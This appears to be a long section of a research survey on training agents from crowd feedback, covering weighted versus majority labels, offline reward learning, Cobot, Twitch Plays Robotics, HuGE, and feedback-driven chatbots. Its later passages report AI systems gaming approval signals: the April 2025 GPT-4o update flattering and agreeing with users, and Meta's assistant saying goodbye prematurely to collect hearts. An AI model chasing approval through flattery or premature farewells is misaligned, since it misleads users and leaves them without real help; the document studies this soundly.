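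The method can also make labels worse when judges' errors aren't independent. Suppose two of the weak judges always pick whichever robot looks steadier, so their answers are identical and still right 60% of the time. Their covariance is 1, and each now gets nearly three times the weight of a good judge. Together they outvote everyone else, so the weighted label is right only 60% of the time, while a plain majority would be right 74% of the time. Chhan and colleagues cite a proof that the method withstands a small group with a shared bias, but two judges out of five aren't a small group. If several people in a crowd prefer steady robots, weighted labels could favour standing still more than majority labels do.

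### What the weights changed

Chhan and colleagues compared majority labels with weighted labels on clips of a simulated walker, using 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 judges). The weighted labels had fewer errors in about 90% of the crowds. The difference was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points at every crowd size, and it was larger in crowds that mixed good and bad judges. The weighted labels also nearly always had fewer errors than the best single judge.

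They then trained a walker, a four-legged robot and a cheetah for 4 million steps each, using two crowds of 15. Weighting had reduced error by about 4 points in the first crowd and made little difference in the second. With the first crowd, weighted labels led to higher returns than majority labels on all three tasks, and the walker and the four-legged robot came close to the returns they earned with perfect labels. With the second crowd, weighted labels had a smaller advantage.

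Chhan and colleagues think even a four-point gain compounds, because a better reward model leads to better behaviour, and the judges then compare clips of that behaviour in the next round. The result fits this explanation, although two crowds are too few to show how returns depend on label errors.

The published returns average six of the ten runs, because Chhan and colleagues dropped the two best and the two worst. This is a reasonable precaution against outliers, but if one or two walkers had got stuck standing, their runs would probably have been among the two worst and left out of the averages.

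### The minority that vanished

The weights can also reveal judges who want something different. In the hopper test, 11 judges wanted speed and 4 wanted height. After 25,000 training steps, answers about 100 pairs of clips were enough to split the weights into two groups, one above zero and one below. A negative weight reverses a judge's answers, so when a judge who wanted height chose a clip, the system treated the choice as weak evidence against that clip. This makes sense if a judge is malicious or confused, but these four only had a different preference.

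With 150 judges, split 110 to 40, software could separate the two groups automatically by fitting bell curves to the weights. Two curves scored better than one on a standard statistical criterion. Combining each group's answers separately then produced labels with errors of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. By 100,000 steps, when the two groups no longer disagreed, the same procedure found only one group.

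The same thing could happen with a stuck robot. If every clip shows it standing, a designer who looks for factions among the judges may find none, even if they would disagree strongly about which way it should run.

### Careless judges without a vote

Judges can do a lot of damage even when they agree about the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 judges with the same hidden reward but different levels of care. Some were very short-sighted, and the most extreme gave about 89% of the weight in a long clip to its last ten steps. One randomly drawn judge answered each question, so no vote could cancel out the errors.

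PEBBLE, a standard method, reached a return of about 1,000 on the walker with a perfect judge, but only about half that with the 100 imperfect judges. With the imperfect judges, it also failed to learn a workable policy on the four-legged robot. Xue and colleagues don't describe what the failed robots did. The robots may have stood still, fallen over or twitched on the spot.

Their remedy restricts what the reward model can learn from any one answer. The model converts each moment of behaviour into a bell-shaped distribution over a few internal numbers, then converts a sample from that distribution into a reward. Training penalises the distribution for departing from a standard bell curve. A feature of the behaviour therefore affects the reward only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, which one careless judge's quirks rarely do. The method combines the predictions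 of several such models and gives more weight to those whose distributions depart furthest from the standard curve, on the theory that they have detected something in the behaviour.

The penalty has to be surprisingly strong. For the cheetah, increasing the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 raised the return from around 200 to 400, and increasing it to 100 raised the return to nearly 600. With the strongest penalty, the walker did almost as well as with a perfect judge, and the four-legged robot came close.

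A majority vote would also remove many of these mistakes if they are mostly independent, but Xue and colleagues' method gets much of the same benefit with one answer per question instead of 15.

### Real workers and thirty tasks

All these judges are software, but for *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. Their answers cover 30 tasks and more than 15 million time steps of behaviour. Most tasks have 2,000 comparisons, and the clips of walking robots last four seconds.

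Yuan and colleagues filtered out bad answers and do not describe any vote on individual pairs. They included some questions that experts had already answered and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked answers during the work and rewrote task descriptions that people had misunderstood. In a trial on a driving task, showing workers five analysed examples improved their accuracy, and the filter improved it further, to 98% agreement with the experts. A filter like this removes careless workers, but also anyone who disagrees with the experts about what good behaviour is, so the remaining labels are closer to one judge's view than to the varied wishes of the public.

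The instructions for the walker put quality of movement before distance. A robot that walks normally beats one that is slipping or about to fall, even if the second has travelled further. If both are nearly falling or walking abnormally, the better one is whichever keeps a "normal standing posture" for longer or covers more ground. A worker following these instructions could therefore prefer a standing robot to a stumbling one. The stated goal also includes saving energy, and standing still saves energy. The instructions for an ant in a maze avoid this problem by listing stopping as a fault, alongside falling and going the wrong way.

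Yuan and colleagues trained agents on three kinds of reward: the task's hand-written formula, a reward model fitted to synthetic answers from a script that applies the formula, and a reward model fitted to the workers' answers. The scores below are for IQL, the most consistent of their three learning algorithms, with the simpler type of reward model. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Each score is an average over two or three sets of recordings.

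| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 91.6 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Hopper | 90.8 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 62.5 | 60.7 | 57.4 |
| Ant in a small maze | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 69.8 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| Ant in a large maze | 36.1 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| Hand turning a pen | 96.7 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Hand opening a door | 37.7 | 36.2 | 36.9 |
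| Hand using a hammer | 44.0 | 43.2 | 31.0 |

On the walker and hopper, the crowd's answers were as useful as the script's, and both led to lower scores than the formula. In the mazes, an ant scores only by reaching the goal, so one that stood still would score nothing. The ants trained on crowd answers reached the goal about as often as those trained on the formula.

The simulated hand has 24 degrees of freedom, but crowd answers didn't do consistently worse on it than on the simpler robots. The low hammer score comes almost entirely from one set of expert recordings. The average on that set was 91 with a standard deviation of 62 over three runs, so at least one run must have failed badly. On the other two hammer sets, every kind of reward led to a score below 2.

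In each of five Atari games, agents trained on the crowd's answers scored higher than agents trained on the script's. The difference was largest in Breakout, at 33.5 against 3.0, though training on the game's own score led to 79.9. In simulated driving, the crowd-trained car completed 70% of left turns, compared with 53% for a car trained on a carefully tuned formula. In one example, it stopped behind a waiting vehicle that the other car hit. Its average speed at this junction was slightly higher than the other car's, so it wasn't generally timid there. But on a straight road it was slower and reached its goal less often, 62% of the time against 71%.

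### Why recordings can hide an easy behaviour

In the comparisons above, all of Yuan and colleagues' agents learned offline, from fixed recordings instead of practice. Such agents can do well even when the reward is wrong, so their scores are a poor test of whether a crowd's reward leads to easy behaviours.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers, or the true reward multiplied by −1. In one set of recordings, a moderately good hopper fell after 457 of 1,000 steps on average. An algorithm called ATAC, trained on these recordings with the true reward, kept the hopper up for 808 steps. With any of the three wrong rewards, it kept the hopper up for more than 997. The hopper kept hopping and generally scored well on the true reward even when trained with the reversed reward,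 which penalises every upright step and any forward speed and so should have made it fall at once.

An offline agent can't check what an unrecorded action would do, so most offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic about such actions. In Li and colleagues' simple illustration, each action carries a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times it appears in the recordings. An action recorded 100 times carries a tenth of the penalty of one recorded once. To keep the total penalty low, the agent has to stay in familiar situations for the whole episode.

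The recordings of the hopper stop when it falls, and Li and colleagues deleted the final steps that showed the falls themselves. An agent that falls therefore reaches states that aren't in the recordings, unlike one that keeps hopping as in the longest recordings. If the recorded robot was always hopping, standing still for 1,000 steps is presumably missing from the recordings too, so the agent avoids it whatever the judges prefer.

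Li and colleagues found limits to this effect. The half-cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so staying close to the recorded behaviour doesn't favour good running. In most cases, a half-cheetah trained with a wrong reward did no better than roughly match that behaviour. Recordings from many different policies also give agents more ways to stay close to what was recorded, some of them bad, so agents needed a better reward to choose among them.

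Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already noticed the problem while using a different algorithm. They gave every step the same reward, equal to the average in the recordings. The hopper's return was 1,193 with this constant reward and 1,152 with the true reward, and the half-cheetah's was 3,984 and 4,096 respectively. They recommend testing reward models only on tasks where a constant reward clearly fails. One such task is steering a ball through a maze, which they also tested using six people's answers to questions. The pooled answers worked better than most individuals' answers, perhaps only because there were more answers in the pool.

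The half-cheetah allows a rough check on how much Yuan and colleagues' crowd contributed, because both they and Li and colleagues trained it with an algorithm called CQL on the same public recordings:

| Half-cheetah recordings | Hand-written reward (Yuan and colleagues) | Crowd answers (Yuan and colleagues) | All rewards zero (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality | 47.0 | 43.4 | 43.2 |
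| Mixed, from earlier in training | 45.0 | 41.9 | 34.2 |
| Medium and expert | 95.6 | 62.7 | 81.2 |

The crowd's reward clearly beat a reward of zero on only one of the three sets. The two teams used different code and settings, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence. Still, the recordings alone could account for most of the score on the other two sets.

Some of the robots trained on crowd answers did fail. With CQL on the mixed recordings, the hopper scored 1.8, compared with 95.1 under the hand-written reward. It almost certainly wasn't standing still, because a hopper that stood for the whole episode would score roughly 30 from the survival bonus. Li and colleagues' hopper, trained on the same recordings with the same algorithm but a zero reward, scored 1.9 and fell after about 25 steps. Training on scripted answers failed in the same way, so the crowd's answers probably weren't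 the cause.

A few other hoppers and walkers trained on crowd answers scored between 20 and 27. The scores alone don't show whether these agents stood for much of the episode or moved well for a while and then fell.

Offline training can also make an easy behaviour permanent. If the recordings mostly show a robot standing, a pessimistic agent may keep standing even if every judge wants it to walk. Li and colleagues warn that when recordings are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour.

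### The missing observation

None of these experiments reports a robot that learned from majority labels and ended up standing still. Chhan and colleagues' study is the only one that combines majority labels with robots that practise for themselves, but it was unlikely to produce such a robot. Its judges shared a hidden reward for walking or running, so a majority could prefer standing only by mistake. The robots also explored on their own before anyone judged them, which gave the first clips some variety. The hopper test included judges with conflicting goals, but no robot was trained on their labels.

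In one encouraging case, Yuan and colleagues let a walker explore for 20,000 steps and then trained it on 200 human answers while it practised. It learned to do several front flips in a row, which is much harder than standing still. But they describe no vote in this experiment either, and they present it as a demonstration, without counting successes and failures.

A direct test would give judges conflicting goals from the robot's first clips onwards and train separate copies on majority, weighted and pooled labels. It would report speed and posture separately for every run. It would also need a copy trained on a formula that rewards walking, because if that copy stands still too, the search is at fault rather than the vote.

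## Open online crowds as the source of reward

People in an open online crowd come and go, judge by their own tastes and mostly give no feedback at all, whereas hired judges answer every question the system sends them and usually have instructions about what good behaviour is. Three systems have learned from such crowds: a chat program called Cobot, a population of simulated robots on the streaming site Twitch, and ChatGPT. Each had an easy way to avoid complaints. Cobot could stay silent, the robots could move about aimlessly, and ChatGPT could agree with its users.

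### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world, opened in 1990, where users walk between rooms, chat and act out gestures by typing. Cobot, a software agent, logged in like any other user, spent most of its time in the busy Living Room and answered questions about who interacted with whom. In May 2000, its developers let it start speaking unprompted and learn from the users' reactions. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report on the first five months after this change in *Cobot*.

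Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four raised a topic from sport or politics. Two started a "roll call", a local word game that users join if they agree with a phrase. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues included silence so that Cobot could learn to be quiet (*Cobot in LambdaMOO*, 2006).

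Users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot at any time. The software also counted gestures such as hugs and spankings, but gave them less weight. It credited all feedback to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had chosen most recently. Cobot also answered questions between these actions, so the software might credit a reward meant for a good answer to an earlier remark about politics, or to a decision to stay silent.

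Cobot took 63,123 actions in the five months, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or 5%. That is an average of about 12 rated actions per user, spread over nine kinds of action, but most users rated fewer. One user, whom the developers call User M, rated 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received feedback.

### One value function per user

Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, which estimated the long-term reward that user would give for each action in each situation. When several users were in the room, it drew its next action from a mixture of the policies it had learned for them.

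Isbell and colleagues had three reasons for this design. Users plainly had different tastes. Learning a single value function would have required far more feedback than the community gave, because the function would have had to capture how the presence of each of about 250 people changed the value of every action. The developers also expected a few people to do most of the training, as User M did, and wanted to limit those people's influence over everyone else's conversation.

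The design also affects how easily Cobot can end up silent. Suppose three users are in the room, each with a different favourite topic. Each rewards their favourite with 1 and punishes the other two topics with 0.4. If Cobot added up everyone's feedback, each topic would earn 0.2 and silence would earn nothing, so Cobot would talk. If a majority vote decided each topic, every topic would lose by two to one and Cobot would keep quiet. With separate value functions, Cobot takes turns between the three favourites.

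Taking turns can also do worse than adding up the feedback. If the punishments are as large as the rewards, each of the three users gives an average of −1/3 per remark, and all of them would be happier if Cobot said nothing. Adding up the feedback would correctly lead Cobot to stay silent, but taking turns would keep it raising topics.

For the details of combining users' rewards, Isbell and colleagues refer to a method by Shelton, one of Cobot's developers. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton points out that people reward on different scales, and that someone who gives rewards twice as large shouldn't get twice the control. The method therefore gives everyone present an equal vote and lets them concentrate their votes on the situations that matter most to them.

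One of Shelton's simulations shows why this is better than averaging people's wishes. An agent starts in the middle of a row of nine places and moves left or right. At each end is a one-way door, with a path behind it that leads back to the middle. One user rewards the agent for going through the left door, and the other rewards it for going through the right. If the agent adds up the rewards, it keeps going through the same door for ever, and the user who rewards the other door gets nothing.

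If the agent averages the two users' ideal policies, it is equally likely to step left or right everywhere in the row, so it spends most of its time hovering near the middle. From there, it would need 16 steps on average to reach a door, compared with about 5 if it picked a side and kept going. This hovering is similar to standing still, even though both users want the agent to move. Under Shelton's method, both users put most of their votes on the middle, where they disagree most. The agent chooses a direction at random there and then completes the loop.

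### Why the policies stayed near uniform

All of Cobot's adjustable weights started at zero, which made the nine actions equally likely, at 11% each. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to these equal probabilities. A dozen ratings aren't enough to rank nine actions, and Isbell and colleagues suspect that many users had no strong or consistent preferences to learn.

A policy's entropy measures how varied it is, from 0 when one action is certain to 2.2 when all nine actions are equally likely. User M's policy had an entropy of 0.03 and chose roll calls 99% of the time. Another dedicated trainer, User S, gave feedback on 69 actions. User S's policy had an entropy of 1.93 and chose comments on the mood of the room 38% of the time. When either user entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards that user's favourite actions, and it shifted back when the user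 left.

A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had just been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. For such users, whether Cobot should stay silent could depend on what had just happened.

### Why the reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, although a rising average is the usual sign of success in reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that tastes change: LambdaMOO's users value novelty, and a feature they enjoy at first can come to irritate them. The second is that users stop giving feedback once Cobot behaves as they want, because they see no need to keep praising it or to punish an occasional mistake.

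The total amount of feedback fell, counting both rewards and punishments. This suggests that people had not simply become annoyed, since punishments should then have replaced rewards. They may have been satisfied, but they could also have lost interest in Cobot. The best evidence for satisfaction comes from Users M and S, who both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked. But they are only two people, and either could have been both satisfied and bored.

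Fading feedback would be a serious problem for a robot that trains on live approval. If judges cheer its first steps and then take walking for granted, the reward for walking falls to that for standing still just as the robot gets good at it. A reward model that keeps the earlier answers avoids this because it still predicts the judges' original enthusiasm.

### When silence would win

An action's average reward from a user is the rate of praise times the size of the praise, minus the rate of punishment times the size of the punishment, ignoring any effect on later feedback. Silence gives people little to react to, so its average reward is close to zero. Misdirected feedback meant for Cobot's answers doesn't change which action is best if it is credited equally often to all nine actions. Silence is therefore the best action for a user only if punishment outweighs praise for each of the other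 eight.

Suppose a user praises 2% of Cobot's remarks and punishes 3%, with praise counting as +1 and punishment as −1. A remark then earns −0.01 on average, so Cobot does better by staying silent, which earns 0. But if the same user praises 3% of roll calls and punishes 2%, a roll call earns +0.01 on average, which is more than silence earns, however annoying the other six kinds of remark are.

Cobot is more likely to learn to stay silent because gestures such as hugs count for less than formal rewards. If users hug Cobot after 3% of its remarks and formally punish it after 1%, and a hug counts for 0.3 of a formal reward, the average reward per remark is 0.009 − 0.010 = −0.001. Silence then earns slightly more than speaking, although users approved three times as often as they disapproved. Silence can also earn more if users stop praising remarks sooner than they stop punishing them, for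 example because regulars take a good joke for granted while newcomers still find it irritating.

Isbell and colleagues report no user for whom Cobot learned to prefer silence. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how they tuned how often the program spoke before releasing it, because users had little patience with talkative software. Users could also type a command that stopped Cobot from speaking aloud for a while. These limits may have made the learning algorithm less likely to learn silence on its own.

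Cobot was nearly silent when it first arrived. It could only answer one or two basic questions about itself, and about 3 in every 1,000 events in the room involved it. After it began to answer questions about people's social lives, that rose to more than 50 in every 1,000. Its developers compare the early Cobot to a new piece of furniture. It seems to have bothered hardly anyone, but people also rarely interacted with it.

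### Twitch Plays Robotics

Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont streamed simulated robots on Twitch, a site where people mostly watch others play video games. Viewers could type any command into the chat. Every three minutes, the software gave the robots the command that viewers had typed most often. Each robot then performed for 30 seconds, and viewers voted yes or no on whether it was obeying.

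*Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind*, by Anetsberger and Bongard, describes a first run in which the robots did not learn while people watched. The stream started in October 2015 and alternated between a body with two joints and one with six. Each joint swung back and forth with random speed, width and timing. The 424 participants cast 7,503 votes, of which 28% were yes. The researchers ended the run after 22 days, when hardly anyone was still watching.

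"Jump" was the most popular command, with 385 three-minute rounds, followed by "walk forward" with 58. In about 78% of the jump performances that received votes, every vote was no, so this crowd didn't approve of just any movement. Anetsberger and Bongard later trained small networks to predict the votes from the robots' touch sensors, and the networks did better than chance for both bodies. Robots that spent less time touching the ground tended to get more approval, as they should if voters were judging jumping.

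However, only 11% of the performances received any votes, and those that did received an average of 1.2. Most of the "crowd judgements" were therefore one person's opinion, and a rule for combining votes would have made little difference.

### Evolving robots for approval

In *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017) ran the stream again for 31 days, this time letting the votes change the robots. The 550 users cast 12,247 yes or no votes and 4,982 likes and dislikes. The robots had ten kinds of body, from a ball with one motor to a branching tree with 30.

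The robots evolved instead of learning individually. The software kept a population of 50 and repeatedly compared two at random. One robot beat the other if it had a better balance of yes over no votes, had a better balance of likes over dislikes, and had performed no more often. A slightly altered copy of the winner then replaced the loser. A robot's score therefore combined its votes under every command it had received.

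Behaviour that suits the most common command has an advantage. If nobody typed a command during a three-minute window, the robots received "move", which almost any motion satisfies. Among performances that received votes, "move" was the most common command for every kind of body, and most votes under it were yes.

Suppose a robot performs ten times and gets one vote each time. If six of the commands are "move" and the robot wriggles whatever the command, it could get six yes votes and four no votes, a score of +2. A robot that only curled up, even perfectly, would score −8 if just one of the ten commands asked for that. So aimless motion is a good strategy even if viewers vote honestly on every command, while standing still is a bad one because it fails the default command.

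The researchers behind Twitch Plays Robotics tried to discourage viewers from choosing commands that are too easy to obey. According to the project's *FAQs*, a command's score on the public leaderboard depended on how quickly its yes votes were increasing, so a command like "be a robot", which always gets a yes, would score poorly. But this score did not affect which robots survived.

They also found that evolution by votes alone didn't produce enough interesting new behaviour to keep people watching, so they ran a second population of 200 robots without viewers. Each of these robots performed twice, with its command input set to opposite extremes, and its score was the distance between the two paths it took. A robot that stood still or moved in exactly the same way both times scored zero. One robot from this population joined the main one every hour, which made up about 740 of the somewhat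 more than 2,000 new robots over the run. Much of the variety viewers saw therefore came from a written formula that penalised doing nothing.

Mahoor and colleagues did not see the robots obey more commands over time. They mainly blame forgetting, because a robot that had evolved to obey one command was likely to be eliminated under the next. They also suspect the way the robots received commands, each as a random number fed into a single input. The shortage of votes probably contributed too. With two performances a minute for 31 days, there was only about one vote for every seven performances.

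*Crowd grounding*, by Matthews and Bongard, describes a much longer run, from May 2019 to March 2020, that fixed some of these problems. The robots received commands in a form that captured similarities in meaning. They also appeared in pairs, and viewers chose the more obedient of the two, so aimless motion now earned approval only if viewers judged it more obedient than the other robot's motion. Viewers gave feedback on only 1.2% of the more than two million performances. Half of the 827 people who gave feedback did so no more than about six times, while one did so 3,963 times.

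The robots improved only a little over the generations, with a correlation of 0.126 between a robot's approval and the number of generations its ancestors had survived. Almost 60% of brand-new robots got only negative feedback before they died out, compared with about 40% of those from lines that had lasted at least three generations. Robots tended to be good at a few commands and mediocre or poor at the rest. Matthews and Bongard again suspect that too many different commands interfered with each other.

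### Predicting the crowd

Mahoor and colleagues also used the 2017 votes to test whether a network could predict the crowd's reaction from a robot's movements. They needed equal numbers of good and bad examples, but viewers had approved of most performances under the command "move". So they added performances under "stop" and reversed the votes, assuming that viewers would have approved of a robot that failed to stop if the command had been "move".

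Reversing the votes is reasonable for a robot running across the floor. But a robot that only trembles could fail both commands, because it is neither still enough for "stop" nor active enough for "move". Reversing the votes would record its trembling as a success at "move", and a reward model trained on these labels might then give the maximum reward for the smallest twitch.

More motors did not simply make the crowd harder to predict:

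| Body | Motors | Prediction of the crowd's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ball with a pendulum | 1 | Better than chance, worse than the two best |
| Snake | 2 | Better than chance, worse than the two best |
| Stick | 2 | Too few positive examples to test |
| Table | 4 | One of the two best |
| Small tree | 6 | Too few positive examples to test |
| Starfish | 8 | One of the two best |
| Quadruped | 8 | No better than with shuffled votes |
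| Crab | 12 | Similar to the table, worse than the starfish |
| Medium tree | 14 | Better than chance, worse than the two best |
| Large tree | 30 | Similar to the table, worse than the starfish |

The starfish and the quadruped have the same number of legs, segments and motors, yet one was among the easiest to predict and the other the hardest. Mahoor and colleagues suggest that viewers may have agreed more often about some bodies because of how those bodies moved or because fewer of their parts were hidden, but didn't test this.

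The experiment provides little evidence about whether extra joints confuse a reward model, because the researchers averaged the movements of all the joints into one number. Every network received that number and the position of the robot's head, whether the robot had one motor or 30. Each network also had only 200 examples per body to learn from.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about a day.

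OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gives more detail about the training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and reward signals rate them. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their weights determine what the model learns. OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the users' ratings probably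 made the flattery worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

Even a useful extra signal can tip the reward towards flattery if it gets too much weight. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the ratings get 10% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.67 to 0.62. At 20% the two answers tie, and above that the flattering one wins, even while the ratings are still the smaller part of the reward.

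Neither account gives the weights or says how the model would have behaved without the new signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says several of the changes may have contributed. The case is good evidence that a reward from users can push a model towards agreement, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What the tests missed

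OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Such tests measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same feedback that had just become part of the training reward. A model that has learned to collect approval will do well on that measure even if its answers have not improved.

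The best warning came from a few experienced testers who talked to the model before release and felt that something was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive metrics than to the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

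One could make the same mistake with the PyBullet robots, some of which earned more reward by holding a posture than others did by walking. In both cases, someone had to look at the behaviour itself.

### Teaching a chatbot to say goodbye

Meta has published much better measurements of how a reward from users changes a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would attach a heart emoji to a message from the company's assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

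| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The trained assistant started to end conversations too early, even saying goodbye to people who had only just said hello. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes repeated its farewell over several turns, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

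Saying goodbye is probably the closest a chatbot has come to the easy behaviour of standing still, because it is a safe reply to almost anything and it ends the work. Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts, though. In a million replies, the most heavily trained version said "bye" about 20,800 more times than the original. If each extra goodbye raised the chance of a heart by 0.1 percentage points, together they would add about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and Han and colleagues think it was the assistant's more cheerful tone.

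Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. But the model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals of harmful requests. Predicting the crowd more accurately wouldn't stop it from favouring goodbyes or marking down refusals, because users do give hearts to goodbyes and rarely give them to refusals.

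### When nobody responds

All these systems had to decide what a lack of feedback means:

| System | Behaviour that drew feedback | Effect of no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot | 5% of actions | A reward of 0, between praise and punishment |
| Twitch robots, 2015 | 11% of performances | Left out of the training data |
| Twitch robots, 2019–20 | 1.2% of performances | No change to the robot's record |
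| Meta's assistant | 0.1% of messages | Counted as a failure to earn a heart |

Cobot got no more reward for an action that people ignored than for staying silent. Meta's assistant got the same credit for a correct answer that a satisfied user read and used as for a useless one, unless the user added a heart. This favours replies that invite a reaction over replies that solve the problem. Han and colleagues increased messages with hearts to 10% of the training data, which makes hearts easier to learn from but doesn't show what users who left no heart thought.

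OpenAI doesn't say how many answers get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who click may differ from people who don't. If users who enjoy praise click more often than users who find it tiresome, the ratings can favour flattery even when most users dislike it.

### Silence, motion and agreement

Cobot's silence, the Twitch robots' aimless motion and ChatGPT's agreement were all easy to find. Cobot stayed silent one time in nine before it had learned anything. The robots moved in the first run because their joints followed random waves, and a chatbot's training text includes enough polite conversation for it to learn how to agree. None of these agents had to learn a long sequence of movements to do better, as a standing robot must before it can walk. If agents like these settle on the easy option, the reward is a more likely cause than a failure to find something better.

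The crowds rewarded the three behaviours differently. Silence mostly earned nothing, so Cobot would have chosen it only to escape punishment. Motion earned approval under "move", but the 2015 crowd rejected most of it under "jump". Agreement earned praise directly, and it is the only one of the three known to have come to dominate an agent's behaviour, in ChatGPT. Removing the option to punish would make silence less attractive to an agent but would not discourage agreement.

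None of these systems rewarded an action according to a majority vote. On Twitch the most popular command won, but the robots' scores reflected the numbers of yes and no votes, and usually there was only one vote. Cobot kept each user's feedback separate, and people who rate ChatGPT's answers each judge their own conversation.

A chatbot's habit of agreeing with users is especially hard for a crowd to correct because each user has a separate conversation. A robot can't run left and right at once, so people who disagree about the direction may settle for one that stands still. A chatbot doesn't need such a compromise because it can tell each user what they want to hear, praising one user's plan and then praising the opposite plan to the next.

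## Using the crowd to direct exploration instead of to set the reward

In the systems described so far, training mostly increased people's approval, so an agent could settle on any easy behaviour that people tolerated. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward both determines which behaviour is best and guides the agent's exploration towards it. The paper's method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses people's answers only to guide exploration.

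### How HuGE works

The designer first chooses a goal, which has to be a state, such as a kitchen with the microwave and two cabinets open. Training then repeats five steps:

1. People see two states that the agent has reached and say which is closer to the goal, or that they don't know.
2. A network learns a rough ranking of states from these answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. The software picks a state that the agent has already reached, favouring those that rank as close to the goal.
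4. The agent starts again from the beginning, returns to that state using its current policy, and then moves at random for a while.
5. The policy learns by imitating the agent's own trips.

The last step works even if every trip has failed. Suppose a robot arm was heading for a cabinet and knocked the microwave open instead. The trip is still a good example of opening the microwave, so the software relabels it with the state the arm reached and trains the policy to repeat those actions when given that state as its goal. This is called hindsight relabelling, and it doesn't use the crowd's answers.

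By the same logic, a robot that stands still throughout a trip has successfully demonstrated how to reach a standing pose. This does little harm in principle, because the policy receives the goal as an input and should stand only when the goal is to stand. In practice, the policy can learn to stand still for other goals too. Torne and colleagues warn that if the agent lingers in one state, the training data fill up with examples of staying there and the policy gets stuck. To prevent this, they end a trip's return phase when the agent stops making progress, and delete the redundant steps.

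### A maze with a misleading corner

In a maze with two rows of three squares, a wall separates the rows except at the right-hand end. The agent starts in the top middle square and the goal is at the bottom left. The only route takes four moves, going right, down, then left twice. People who ignore the wall and judge distance in a straight line will rank the top left corner as closer to the goal than the start is, and the top right corner as the furthest square from the goal.

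Suppose this ranking sets the reward, and each step carries a penalty equal to the straight-line distance to the goal, with neighbouring squares 1 apart. Over ten steps, waiting in the top left corner gives a total penalty of 10. The proper route has penalties of 2.2, 2 and 1 for its first three moves and none after that, so reaching the goal is still better. But if the agent tries one step to the right and comes back, the penalty for those three steps is 4.65 instead of 3. The corner is therefore a local optimum, and an agent that improves by small changes stays there.

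Now suppose the same ranking only decides where to explore. The agent has already seen the start and the top left corner, and can return to any square it has visited. On each trip it returns to one of them and takes one random step along the corridor, in either direction. As in HuGE, the chance of picking a square is proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance), where α sets how far the agent trusts the ranking. The average number of trips needed to reach the goal is:

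| Trust in the ranking | Ranked by true walking distance | Ranked by straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
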